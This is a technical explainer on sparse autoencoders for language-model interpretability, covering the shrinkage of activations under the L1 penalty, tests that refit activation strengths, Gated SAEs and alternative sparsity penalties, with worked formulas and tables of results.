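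The untied row in our example has a score of 1 and a cosine of 0.6, so a wide angle alone isn't a defect. Brzozowski and Chung found two groups of latents, with scores near 0 and near 1, in every modern SAE design they examined. Latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65), while the correlation with automated interpretability scores was weaker (0.32). Bricken and colleagues had used the same dot product in 2023, together with density and bias, to separate mostly interpretable latents from the very rare ones.

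Brzozowski and Chung then fixed the score at 1 for every latent but let the angle vary. Their method stores an unrestricted vector for each encoder row and adds the multiple of the decoder column that brings the dot product of row and column to 1. In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the share of dead latents from about 20 per cent to nearly zero. Reconstruction improved at equal L0, and SAEs trained from different random seeds agreed more closely.

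This is better evidence than the correlations because it changes the score directly. It supports a compromise between tied and fully independent weights, in which the encoder row may tilt freely away from its decoder column but must still respond to that column with a slope of 1. However, the constraint does not remove the effect of the bias: with a bias of −0.2, a feature of strength t on its own still gives an activation of t − 0.2. The main runs used 50 million tokens, far fewer than the 8 billion of Bricken and colleagues, although the gains in reconstruction and dead latents held up at 500 million. In a test of removing an unwanted concept from a classifier, ordinary training still did slightly better on Gemma at an L0 of up to about 110.

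A latent with an accurate decoder column can also be a poor detector of its feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE may learn a decoder column that exactly matches a feature's direction, while the latent almost never fires for that feature because other latents fire instead. Mean max cosine similarity would not detect this failure.

The decoder column still seems the better choice for comparing what latents mean. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the angle between the encoder row and decoder column as natural and benign, because the row separates inputs that should activate the latent from those that shouldn't, while the column represents the concept. It also reports that latents with more similar columns tended to have more similar written explanations, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.42.

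Liu and Deng's results show that we can miss what a latent responds to if we look only at its decoder column. They compared encoder rows with the vectors for input tokens, and decoder columns with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. For each comparison, they counted the latents that matched a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents passed the decoder test in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. Many passed the encoder test in the first layers, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. Many early latents apparently respond to particular input tokens without promoting any particular output.

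Liu and Deng note that setting a latent to zero removes its decoder column's contribution, so the resulting change in the model's predictions is evidence about what the latent writes. To test what its encoder detects, we have to vary the input and observe when the latent fires.

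## Shrinkage of feature activations under the L1 penalty

For a single latent with a column of length one, the best activation under the L1 penalty is g − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, where g is the dot product of the column with the input. If no other feature interferes, g is the feature's true strength, so the activation is λ/2 below that strength whenever the latent fires.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this for a loss that averages the squared error over the d entries. With a coefficient c on the L1 term, the activation becomes g − cd/2. Their own SAEs had d = 512 and c = 0.002, which corresponds to λ = 1.024 with a summed error. Every active latent then loses 0.512:

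| True strength | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.49 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

The L1 penalty lowers the activations of active features by a constant amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their activation, and features with a strength below 0.512 get an activation of zero. This also exaggerates differences between features. A feature five times as strong as another can get an activation about nine times as high.

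Training produces this error because lowering the activation slightly from an exact reconstruction reduces the L1 penalty by λ per unit of activation, while barely raising the squared error. Further shrinkage keeps reducing the total loss until the unsquared error reaches λ/2. For the feature of strength 5, the loss is 5.12 with the exact code and 4.86 with the shrunken one.

A loss of 0.512 matters more when the inputs are smaller. It is about 2 per cent of the average input length under Anthropic's scaling to √d, but about half if the average length is 1. We can therefore infer little about shrinkage from a coefficient copied from a paper without its input scaling.

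The formula contains no term for how often a feature occurs. If a feature of strength g is present on a fraction p of tokens and its latent has activation a on those tokens, the average loss is

p[(g − a)² + λa]

Changing p rescales the whole expression but leaves its minimum in the same place. Wright and Sharkey left out the biases for simplicity, however, and a decoder bias does bring frequency in. Training can shift b_d slightly towards a common feature, which supplies part of the feature's vector without any penalty, at the price of a small error on the tokens where the feature is absent. With the best such shift, the activation falls short by

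λ/(2(1 − p))

while the reconstruction of a token with the feature still falls short by only λ/2. For a feature on one token in a thousand, the difference is negligible. For a feature on half of all tokens, the loss of activation doubles. This may be part of the reason that Wright and Sharkey did find an effect of frequency when they measured shrinkage in a real model.

### When several latents are active

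Suppose we know which latents are active in the best L1 code, and let D be the matrix of their columns. If these columns are linearly independent, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

f = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀx − (λ/2)(DᵀD)⁻¹1

where 1 is a vector of ones. The first term is the least-squares code, the one that reconstructs x best with those latents. The second term is the shrinkage. If the columns are perpendicular, DᵀD is the identity matrix and each latent loses λ/2 as before.

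For two columns with cosine ρ, each latent loses

λ/(2(1 + ρ))

With λ/2 = 0.512, this gives:

| Cosine between the columns | Loss per latent | Length of the missing vector |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

When latents with similar decoder columns fire together, each activation shrinks less than it would if its latent fired alone, because each column partly makes up for the other's shortfall. Activations shrink more when the columns point in partly opposite directions, because their contributions partly cancel and the L1 penalty still applies to activation that adds little to the output.

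This makes an activation depend on which other latents are active. For example, a feature of strength 1 whose latent has a cosine of 0.8 with a neighbouring latent gets an activation of 0.49 when it occurs alone. When the neighbouring feature is also present and strong enough to keep its latent on, the activation rises to 0.72, although the first feature hasn't changed. A feature of strength 0.4 would get an activation of zero alone, but about 0.12 alongside a strong neighbour. These values are for the optimal code, which a one-pass encoder can only approximate.

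When three or more latents are active, the penalty can increase the activation of one of them. Suppose two columns have a cosine of 0.4 to each other, and a third lies roughly between them, with a cosine of 0.8 to both. If all three latents stay active, the outer two each lose 0.85 and the middle one gains 0.85. The weights that best approximate the middle column from the outer two add up to 1.14. Because this sum exceeds 1, moving activation from the outer latents to the middle one lowers the L1 norm. The same threshold of 1 appears in Zhao and Yu's condition for selecting the right latents.

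The L1 penalty lowers the total activation. An optimal L1 code minimizes the sum of reconstruction error and penalty, so any code with a smaller error must have a larger L1 norm. Refitting the code to reduce its error therefore always raises the sum of its activations, although individual activations may rise or fall.

### Refitting the strengths

Nobody knows the true strengths of a language model's features, so we can't compare activations with them. But we can check whether higher activations would reconstruct the input better. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran this test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and TopK autoencoders, which don't have one.

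They ran the encoder on each input to find which latents were active. Then they held that set and the decoder fixed, and adjusted only the strengths of the active latents to minimise the squared error. They used projected gradient descent, which takes ordinary gradient steps and resets any negative activation to zero. Versions of this procedure predate SAEs, including the relaxed lasso in statistics and the k-SVD algorithm in dictionary learning.

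The direction in which refitting changes the activations is better evidence of shrinkage than a fall in the error. An L1 penalty should leave activations too low on average, whereas an encoder that is merely inaccurate should set some too high and others too low. The error would fall in either case, because no encoder estimates strengths perfectly and refitting can only improve the reconstruction.

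Activations in the ReLU autoencoders rose on average after refitting. In the TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction. This is good evidence that the penalty causes the shrinkage, because the TopK autoencoders also have a one-pass encoder but no penalty.

Refitting noticeably reduced squared error for both the ReLU and TopK autoencoders, and it improved the language model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced its activations. However, it closed only part of the gap between the two. The rest must come from the choice of active latents and the decoder columns, which the test held fixed.

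### The same test with known features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit of SAEs by the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, repeats the test on a small artificial model. The model compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and recovers them through a ReLU. Each feature is absent with probability 0.95 and otherwise has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The training loss weights each feature 10 per cent less than the one before it. The model represents the 22 most important features and drops the other ten.

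Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations, with three random seeds for each setting. In the audit, a represented feature counts as recovered if some decoder column has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
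| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |

On average, only about 1.1 of the 22 represented features are active per input, so all of these SAEs use more latents than necessary. This probably explains why both methods recover so few features at the higher L0.

Bal ran the refinement test on 5,000 held-out activation vectors, using the two SAEs with an L0 of about 4. Refitting removed 91.2 per cent of the L1 SAE's squared error and raised the activations of its active latents by 22.5 per cent on average. It also removed 64.8 per cent of the TopK SAE's error, but lowered that SAE's average activation by only 0.05 per cent.

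The size of the L1 SAE's error roughly fits the formula. The loss sums the squared error, so each active latent should lose λ/2 = 0.05. If the columns have length one and are nearly perpendicular, 4.4 active latents should add about 4.4 × 0.05² = 0.011 to the squared error. The measured total was 0.0143, 91 per cent of which is 0.013. We shouldn't expect exact agreement, because 128 columns in eight dimensions can't all be close to perpendicular.

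The 91 per cent is a share of the L1 SAE's own error, not of the gap between its error and TopK's. Applying both percentages to the errors in the table gives an error of about 0.0013 for the refitted L1 SAE and about 0.0037 for the refitted TopK SAE. The comparison is rough because the table averages over three seeds, but it suggests that shrinkage caused all of the L1 SAE's disadvantage in reconstruction at this L0. Gao and colleagues found that shrinkage explained only part of the disadvantage on language models. The artificial model is much easier to reconstruct, because four adjustable strengths can fit a large part of a vector with only eight entries.

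### Effects on the dictionary

Refitting a trained SAE doesn't change its columns, so it can't explain why the L1 dictionary recovered 77 per cent of the features and the TopK dictionary recovered all of them. But shrinkage may have affected the columns during training. When the activations are too low, the leftover error points along the active columns. Gradient descent moves each active column towards that error, and so partly towards the other columns active at the same time.

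Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested the effect of correcting shrinkage during training. Their method has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the best non-negative L1 code, refits the strengths of the active latents without the penalty, and only then updates the dictionary. (They halve the squared error in their loss, so an isolated latent loses λ rather than λ/2.)

One experiment compared dictionaries of 12,288 latents trained on Pythia-160M with and without the refitting step, choosing λ separately for each so that both had an L0 of about 110. Refitting raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.69 to 0.92 and reduced the number of dead latents from 9,767 to zero. It also raised the average cosine similarity between matching columns from different random seeds from 0.29 to 0.84. On the image model CLIP, refitting raised the fraction of variance explained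 only from 0.87 to 0.92 and hardly changed the agreement between seeds.

Uncorrected shrinkage can ruin a dictionary but doesn't always. Part of the benefit on Pythia may have come from a lower penalty, since refitting let Choi and colleagues halve λ at a similar L0. Their results also come from a full search for each code, so a ReLU encoder may respond differently.

A separate experiment on ReLU SAEs suggests how much error the encoder itself adds. On synthetic data with 3,072 known features, the learned dictionary columns closely matched the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the SAE explained only 66 per cent of the variance. Searching for a new code for each input with the same dictionary raised this to 89 per cent. Unlike the refinement test, this search could change which latents were active, so the improvement comes from both better selection of latents and better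 activation strengths.

### Matching columns that never fire

Refitting can correct the strength of an active latent but can't switch on an inactive one. The rest of Bal's audit is about inactive latents, and its tests on the artificial model use only TopK SAEs. For each of the 22 represented features, Bal took the latent with the highest absolute cosine to the feature and ran the SAE on inputs that contained only that feature. Bal then set the latent to zero to test whether the feature's output in the artificial model depended on it.

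In the SAE with k = 4, two of the 22 latents never fired on 500 such inputs, although their columns had cosines above 0.999. In a deliberately poor SAE with k = 13, 17 of the 22 never fired. The audit's abstract describes these 17 (77 per cent) as features that had passed the 0.90 test for recovery, but its detailed results list only one of them as passing. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control of numerical rounding, the poor SAE recovered 18 features, and the latents matching three of them never fired. The results changed so much between runs that the audit can't establish how common the problem is.

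All the silent matches in the rerun involved pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, so one latent can be the best match for both features in a pair. But a latent's activation can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. If we force the activation negative, the latent's column produces the other feature, and in Bal's tests this intervention was highly specific to that feature.

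Bal concludes that the SAE learned a single latent for each opposite pair, but this is hard to reconcile with the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE couldn't reconstruct two features that are each present on 5 per cent of inputs, they would add about 0.03 to the average squared error, assuming their directions have a length of about one. The error reported for k = 4 was only 0.0106. Other latents therefore probably reconstruct these features, and may even have columns that point the right way but match the direction slightly less closely. The result is a good reason to check the sign of a match and whether the latent fires, but it is weaker evidence that the SAE has missed a feature.

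Bal also examined a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concept directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with any dictionary column, and one of the seven matching latents never fired for its concept. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The concept directions were estimated from a few prompts, so these results could reflect poor estimates as much as a poor dictionary.

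### Which uses of an SAE shrinkage affects

Shrinkage most obviously distorts comparisons of feature strength. If every active latent loses the same amount, the order of their activations stays correct but the ratios don't. Overlap between columns can also change the order. With λ/2 = 0.512, an isolated feature of strength 1.1 gets an activation of 0.59. A feature of strength 1 gets 0.72 if it occurs with a similar one, at a cosine of 0.8, so it appears stronger than the isolated feature.

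The same activation threshold corresponds to a different true feature strength under each λ. In the one-latent case, an alarm that goes off at an activation of 1 requires a true strength of 1.512. This isn't a problem if we choose the threshold from the activations of the same SAE, but we can't reuse that threshold for an SAE with a different λ.

Shrinkage also matters when researchers replace the model's original activations with the reconstruction. If 50 active latents have perpendicular columns and each activation is short by 0.512, the reconstruction is missing a vector of length 3.6. Wieciech and colleagues warn that underestimated activations can systematically distort the reconstruction and lower the loss recovered. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which uses SAEs to trace computations through a model, therefore describes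 further training on reconstruction error alone, with the encoder fixed to keep the code sparse.

A similar problem arises when a researcher tries to remove a feature from a model by subtracting a latent's contribution from the activation vector x. For an isolated feature, the subtraction leaves behind a strength of 0.512, which is about a tenth of a feature of strength 5 but about half of a feature of strength 1. If the model's behaviour hardly changes, the reason may be that much of the feature is still there.

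Shrinkage does not affect conclusions that depend only on which latents fire. Refitting leaves the support unchanged, so the L0, each latent's density and the texts on which it fires also stay the same, and explanations based on those texts need no correction. An inactive latent is less informative than an active one, because the penalty that shrinks strong activations also sets weak ones to zero.

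Rajamanoharan and colleagues distinguish the encoder's job of detecting which features are active from its job of estimating how strong they are. The encoder needs the L1 penalty for detection, but the penalty only adds bias to the estimates.

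## Choosing features first and estimating their strength second

One way to remove this bias is to let the L1 penalty choose which latents fire and then estimate their strengths without it. Statisticians do the same with the lasso, using it to select variables and then running an ordinary least-squares regression on the selected ones. Belloni and Chernozhukov found in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (2010) that the refitted estimates do at least as well as the lasso's own and sometimes much better. If the lasso selects exactly the right variables, refitting gives the same result as a regression run with those variables known in advance.

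The largest gains require the lasso to have selected all the right variables and not too many others.

An SAE produces a new code for every token, so refitting as statisticians do would require a separate optimisation for each token. Gao and colleagues did this to test for shrinkage, but it means a single encoder pass no longer produces the final code. The methods below instead learn a correction during training and apply it to every token.

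### Refitting a trained autoencoder

Wright and Sharkey tried this in February 2024 on SAEs that they had already trained with an L1 penalty. They had trained one SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each of Pythia-70M's six layers, making six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. An average of 13 to 81 latents were active per token, depending on the layer. The reconstructions were on average 84 to 89 per cent as long as the inputs in the first five layers and 99.5 per cent as long in the last layer.

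Wright and Sharkey then gave each latent a learned scale s_i, so that its contribution became s_i f_i d_i, and trained again on reconstruction error alone. To keep the code sparse, they had to freeze the encoder. When they trained any part of it, even just the biases and scales, many more latents became active. Without a penalty, training can lower a firing threshold whenever an extra active latent reduces the error slightly.

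With the encoder frozen, L0 stayed the same and the reconstructions improved:

| Trained parts | Squared error removed | Perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, with its usual loss | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scales | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scales and b_d | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scales, b_d and decoder columns | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The perplexity gap is the rise in the language model's perplexity when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The first row is a control, which shows that extra training alone barely helped. In the last row, refitting changed the dictionary slightly as well as the strengths. The average cosine between a dictionary column before and after refitting was 0.983, an angle of about 11 degrees.

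These gains are small compared with the 91 per cent of squared error that refitting removed in Bal's artificial model. In the fifth layer, about 50 latents were active per token, and at this L1 coefficient shrinkage lowers an isolated latent's activation by 0.512. If the active columns were perpendicular, shrinkage would account for 50 × 0.512², or about 13, of the total squared error of about 33. Refitting should then have removed about two fifths of the error, but it removed about a tenth.

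Overlap between columns could explain the difference. If the average cosine between active columns were only 0.05, the shrinkage error would fall from 13 to about 4. Another possible reason is that the penalty subtracts a constant, which scaling can correct at only one strength. Suppose a feature appears equally often at strengths 1 and 5, and its latent gives 0.49 and 4.49. The scale with the lowest squared error is 1.125, which turns these activations into 0.55 and 5.05. The strong activation is now about right, but the weak one is still little more than half of what it should be.

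A reader of Wright and Sharkey's post asked why they didn't add the constant back instead. This would work perfectly for isolated latents but would overcorrect overlapping ones, because their activations fall by less than λ/2. The Gated SAE, described below, learns both a scale and an offset for each latent.

### An unexpected effect of frequency

Wright and Sharkey's theory predicted that weak latents would need larger scales than strong ones and that a latent's frequency would make no difference. They tested this with the scales they had learned along with the decoder. They focused on one layer and found similar results in the others.

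As predicted, a latent's scale was negatively correlated with the logarithm of its activation strength (−0.71). The absolute rise in activation was almost uncorrelated with it (−0.08), as expected if every latent loses the same amount.

The prediction about frequency failed. Latents that fired more often needed larger scales, with a correlation of 0.79 between the scale and the logarithm of the frequency. The correlation was still 0.65 after controlling for strength. The absolute rise in activation was also larger for latents that fired more often.

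By the formula λ/(2(1 − p)), the decoder bias can make shrinkage worse for common features, but this is probably too small to explain the effect of frequency. At most 81 of the 2,048 latents were active on an average token, so the mean density was 4 per cent or less. At that density, the bias adds only about 4 per cent to the loss of activation. Wright and Sharkey also considered regression dilution, in which noise in the encoder's input lowers a latent's estimated strength. However, they expected it to affect rare latents most, which is the opposite of what they found, and refitting the decoder couldn't correct it, so the effect of frequency remains unexplained.

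### Why short reconstructions don't prove shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey used the length of the reconstructions as their sign of shrinkage. But a reconstruction can be too short simply because it is incomplete. Suppose a researcher fits reconstructions by least squares, with no penalty, and they miss 20 per cent of the variance of data centred on zero. At the best fit, making all the reconstructions slightly longer or shorter would not reduce the error, so on average the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction. By Pythagoras, the average squared lengths then satisfy

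||x||² = ||x̂||² + ||x − x̂||²

The error accounts for 20 per cent of the input's squared length and the reconstruction for the other 80 per cent, so the reconstruction's length is √0.8, or about 89 per cent, of the input's. This ratio is as high as the highest in Wright and Sharkey's first five layers, even though there is no shrinkage here.

Their refit is better evidence. In the fourth layer, training the scales and decoder raised the average length ratio from 0.86 to 0.92. The refit had no penalty pulling activations down, so the remaining 8 per cent shortfall is probably missing variance rather than shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey similarly suggested that it might come from features the encoder missed.

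The ratio is also a poor predictor of how much refitting helps. Refitting removed only 3 per cent of the squared error in the first layer, where the ratio was 0.89, but 12 per cent in the last layer, where the ratio was 0.995, suggesting no shrinkage.

### The relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias, γ. Dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the average squared error. If γ is 0.8, for example, the reconstructions should all be 1.25 times as long. A value of 1 means that no overall rescaling would help, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage.

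To find γ, write a for 1/γ. The average of ||a x̂ − x||² is a quadratic in a, and setting its slope to zero gives

γ = E||x̂||² / E[x̂ · x]

where E stands for the average over tokens. Training code rarely records the dot product x̂ · x, but it follows from three quantities that researchers usually track:

γ = 2E||x̂||² / (E||x̂||² + E||x||² − E||x − x̂||²)

The unpenalised fit that misses 20 per cent of the variance gives 1.6/(0.8 + 1 − 0.2) = 1, as it should.

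The first version of the paper gave the wrong formula for γ. In the comments under the post that announced the paper, the researcher Sam Marks gave a counterexample. For an input of 1 and a reconstruction of ½, γ should be 0.5, but the formula gave 1/√3, or about 0.58. Marks also pointed out that shrinking x to match x̂ and stretching x̂ to match x are different problems whose answers are not reciprocals. For example, if the two vectors are almost perpendicular, the best factor is close to zero in both cases. Shrinking one of two equal-length vectors that point in different directions can always bring them closer, so Marks wondered whether the usual measures of shrinkage captured anything real.

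The team replied that this was why they hadn't used a plain length ratio. Rescaling x̂ gives the unpenalised fit a γ of 1, whereas rescaling x gives a factor of 0.8 and makes an unbiased reconstruction look shrunken. They corrected the equations and replotted their graphs, which changed little because the mistake disappears when γ is 1.

However, γ is a single number for the whole SAE, and strong activations dominate it. In the example with strengths 1 and 5, the scale of 1.125 brings γ to exactly 1, but the weak activation is still 45 per cent too low. The decoder bias is also part of x̂, and the penalty doesn't shrink it. If a large part of x is the same on every token, γ can therefore be close to 1 even when the latents' activations are much too low.

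### How a Gated SAE works

Refitting after training can't change which latents fire, and it leaves the encoder rows as the L1 penalty shaped them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the same 2024 paper, separate the choice of latents from the estimate of their strengths throughout training. Their encoder has two paths:

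gate: π = W_g(x − b_d) + b_g

magnitude: u = ReLU(W_m(x − b_d) + b_m)

If π_i is above zero, latent i has the activation u_i. Otherwise its activation is zero. The decoder is the same as in the baseline.

Two separate encoder matrices would make the SAE 50% larger. To avoid this, each row of W_m is the matching row of W_g multiplied by a learned positive number, exp(r_i). Both paths therefore use the same direction for each latent but can have different scales and offsets. Each latent needs only two more parameters than in the baseline, r_i and its magnitude bias.

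The benefit is easiest to see for one latent with a threshold of 0.5. Let g be the dot product of its row with x − b_d, and let the magnitude path have a scale of 1 and no bias:

| g | Baseline ReLU, bias −0.5 | Gated latent, gate bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the baseline, a latent's activation is the amount by which its input exceeds the threshold, while a gated latent can have a high threshold and still have its activation measured from zero. When the selection and strength steps share encoder rows, the gated encoder is equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU, an activation function that jumps at the threshold.

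A thought experiment in the preprint by Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrates why a high threshold is useful. Suppose a feature is present half of the time. When it is absent, interference gives its latent a dot product that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the dot product averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU with a threshold of 0 measures the feature correctly but also fires on half of the inputs without it. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces these false activations to 16 per cent of the inputs without the feature, but lowers the average correct activation from 2 to 1. Doubling the activations would restore the average but exaggerate the differences between them, turning a dot product of 1.5 into 1 and one of 2.5 into 3. A gated latent with a threshold of 1 has equally few false activations and needs no correction.

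### Training the gate

Like L0, the number of open gates has no usable slope, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Nor can the reconstruction error train the gate through the step from closed to open. The Gated SAE therefore has a loss with three terms:

||x − x̂||² + λ||ReLU(π)||₁ + ||x − x̂_g||²

- The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, using the activations from the magnitude path.
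- The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values.
- In the last term, x̂_g is a reconstruction from the gate values ReLU(π), made with a frozen copy of the decoder.

The last term requires gate values to be high enough to help reconstruct x. Without it, nothing would push the gate biases upwards, and the penalty would close every gate.

The last two terms together are the baseline SAE's loss. A Gated SAE therefore contains an ordinary L1 encoder, whose outputs shrink as usual, but the final code uses only whether each output is above zero. The penalty still has some influence because the two paths share the directions of their rows. Giving each path its own rows, though, made performance slightly worse.

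The frozen copy of the decoder keeps the penalised reconstruction from training the decoder columns. In experiments on a one-layer model, performance fell when the last loss term also trained the decoder. Removing the learned scales caused a smaller drop.

### What gating improved

The team compared Gated and baseline SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they tested MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream at several layers. The extra reconstruction makes each training step up to 50 per cent more expensive, so they gave the baseline 50 per cent more latents. For the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, this meant 196,608 latents against 131,072, and the preprint's tables give these results:

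| SAE | L0 | Increase in prediction loss | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.4 | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| Baseline | 27.8 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Baseline | 46.4 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Gated | 8.2 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Gated | 15.6 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

At an L0 of about 28, the Gated SAE adds half as much prediction loss as the baseline. A Gated SAE would need between 16 and 28 active latents to match the baseline whose L0 is 46.4. This fits the team's claim that Gated SAEs typically need half as many active latents for similar fidelity. At the attention output of the same layer, the reduction in active latents was slightly smaller, roughly 40 per cent.

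At some other sites, the comparison is less fair because the baseline trained badly. In the residual stream at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, only 5 to 39 per cent of the baseline's latents were alive, compared with more than 90 per cent in the sparser Gated SAEs. Several of the baseline SAEs there also had a γ above 1, with one reaching 1.6, which means their reconstructions were too long, the opposite of shrinkage. The team attributed the irregular results at some sites to training difficulties. At layer 20, nearly all latents were alive in most of the baseline SAEs in the table, so those figures are more reliable evidence for gating itself.

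The Gated SAEs' γ was close to 1 in nearly all runs. Shrinkage also appears minimal in later designs without an L1 penalty. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found values close to 1 for both JumpReLU SAEs they trained on medical text and the public Gemma Scope SAEs.

### Better strengths explain only part of the gain

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether shrinkage alone explains why the baseline SAE performs worse than a Gated SAE. On the one-layer model, they froze a trained baseline SAE and learned a scale and an offset for each latent's magnitude. The resulting SAE had the same structure as a Gated SAE but kept the baseline's directions and choice of latents. This correction removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. The rest must come from choosing latents better or from better encoder and decoder directions.

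The team compared the dictionaries alone by discarding the encoders and finding a code for each activation vector with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that readjusts the strengths of all chosen columns at every step. Dictionaries from Gated SAEs gave slightly better reconstructions at most levels of sparsity.

But the best baseline dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was about as good as the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. Baseline dictionaries trained with a weak penalty were often better than those trained with a strong one, even when the search could use only a few latents. A strong L1 penalty may therefore damage the dictionary itself, and gating seems to avoid some of that damage by keeping the penalty from affecting the decoder.

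Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which also developed the Gated SAE, had reached a similar view of learned scales in earlier experiments. The team compared gradient pursuit with two simpler methods that kept the baseline encoder's choice of latents. One learned a scale for each latent after training, and the other kept the encoder's highest activations on each input and optimised their strengths. Gradient pursuit consistently gave better reconstructions than either, and the team concluded that it was also choosing better latents. They had not established whether those latents were as easy to interpret.

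### Are gated latents as interpretable?

Better reconstruction would be of little use if the latents became harder to understand, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a double-blind study of 342 randomly chosen latents, 150 from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters, who were authors or colleagues with experience of SAEs, saw the latents in random order without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. They judged whether each latent's behaviour had an explanation, answering no (0), maybe (1) or yes (2).

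The Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, though the paper gives its level as 90 per cent in one place and 95 per cent in another. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.06, so the team concluded only that the two kinds of latent were similarly interpretable.

The raters concentrated on the texts that activated each latent most strongly, so their ratings provide little evidence about weak activations, where a separate threshold should matter most. The team also suggested that simply removing weak activations from the baseline might close some of the gap in reconstruction at equal L0, because these activations add to L0 but contribute little to the output.

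## Other sparsity penalties for the ReLU autoencoder

A Gated SAE keeps the L1 penalty but uses it mainly to choose latents. A simpler repair keeps the ReLU encoder and changes the shape of the penalty, so that a strong activation costs little more than a moderate one. The loss becomes

||x − x̂||² + λ Σ φ(f_i)

where φ is zero at zero and rises with the activation. For the L1 penalty, φ(f) = f.

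Take one latent with a column of length one, and let g again be the column's dot product with the input. At activation a, the loss is a² − 2ag + λφ(a) plus a constant. For an active latent, its slope is zero where

a = g − λφ′(a)/2

Here φ′(a) is the slope of the penalty at the activation where the latent settles. The bias depends only on how steep the penalty is at that point. The height of the penalty matters too, because it decides whether the latent is worth switching on at all. With λ = 1, three penalties give these activations:

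| Penalty φ(a) | Slope φ′(a) | Activation at true strength 1 | Activation at true strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (L1) | 1 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| √a | 1/(2√a) | 0.70 | 4.89 |
| tanh(a) | 1 − tanh²(a) | 0.67 | 5.00 |

Tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1. It is nearly flat at an activation of 5, so the penalty shrinks that activation by only about 0.0001. The square root never becomes flat, but it gets less steep as the activation grows, and it shrinks an activation of 5 by 0.11.

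### What a flatter penalty costs

L1 is the only convex penalty in the table. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, which creates a local minimum there. Suppose a feature of strength 5 is present and its latent has an activation of only 0.001. Raising the activation reduces the squared error at a rate of about 10 per unit but increases the square-root penalty at a rate of 15.8. Gradient descent therefore pushes the activation down to zero, even though the best value is 4.89. If this happens on every input, the latent dies. Under L1 the penalty rises at a rate of only 1, so the activation grows.

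The square-root penalty also makes the best activation jump as g increases. With λ = 1, the best activation is zero when g is below about 0.94 and 0.63 just above that point. A ReLU's output rises continuously from zero, so the encoder can only approximate the jump.

The tanh penalty avoids the square-root penalty's infinite slope at zero but needs a second setting, a scale factor applied to the activations inside tanh. If we double every activation vector, an L1 autoencoder learns the same dictionary once we double λ, and a square-root autoencoder does so once we multiply λ by about 2.8. Changing λ alone doesn't work for tanh, because tanh(2a) is not a constant multiple of tanh(a). Without the scale factor, tanh is almost the same as L1 for activations around 0.1 and almost a count of the active latents for activations around 10. The scale factor sets where the penalty falls between these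 extremes.

A penalty that levels off also penalizes frequent, strong firing much less than L1 does. A latent that fires at strength 5 on one token in ten adds 0.5 to the average L1 penalty, but only 0.1 to the average tanh penalty.

### Anthropic's tanh penalty

In February 2024, Anthropic described experiments with the penalty

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

in which A is the slope at zero and 1/B is roughly the activation at which the curve starts to level off. A latent on the verge of firing meets the same push towards zero as it would under L1, while a strongly active latent meets almost none. Anthropic suspected that shrinkage was partly responsible for its autoencoders recovering less of the MLP's loss than it had hoped.

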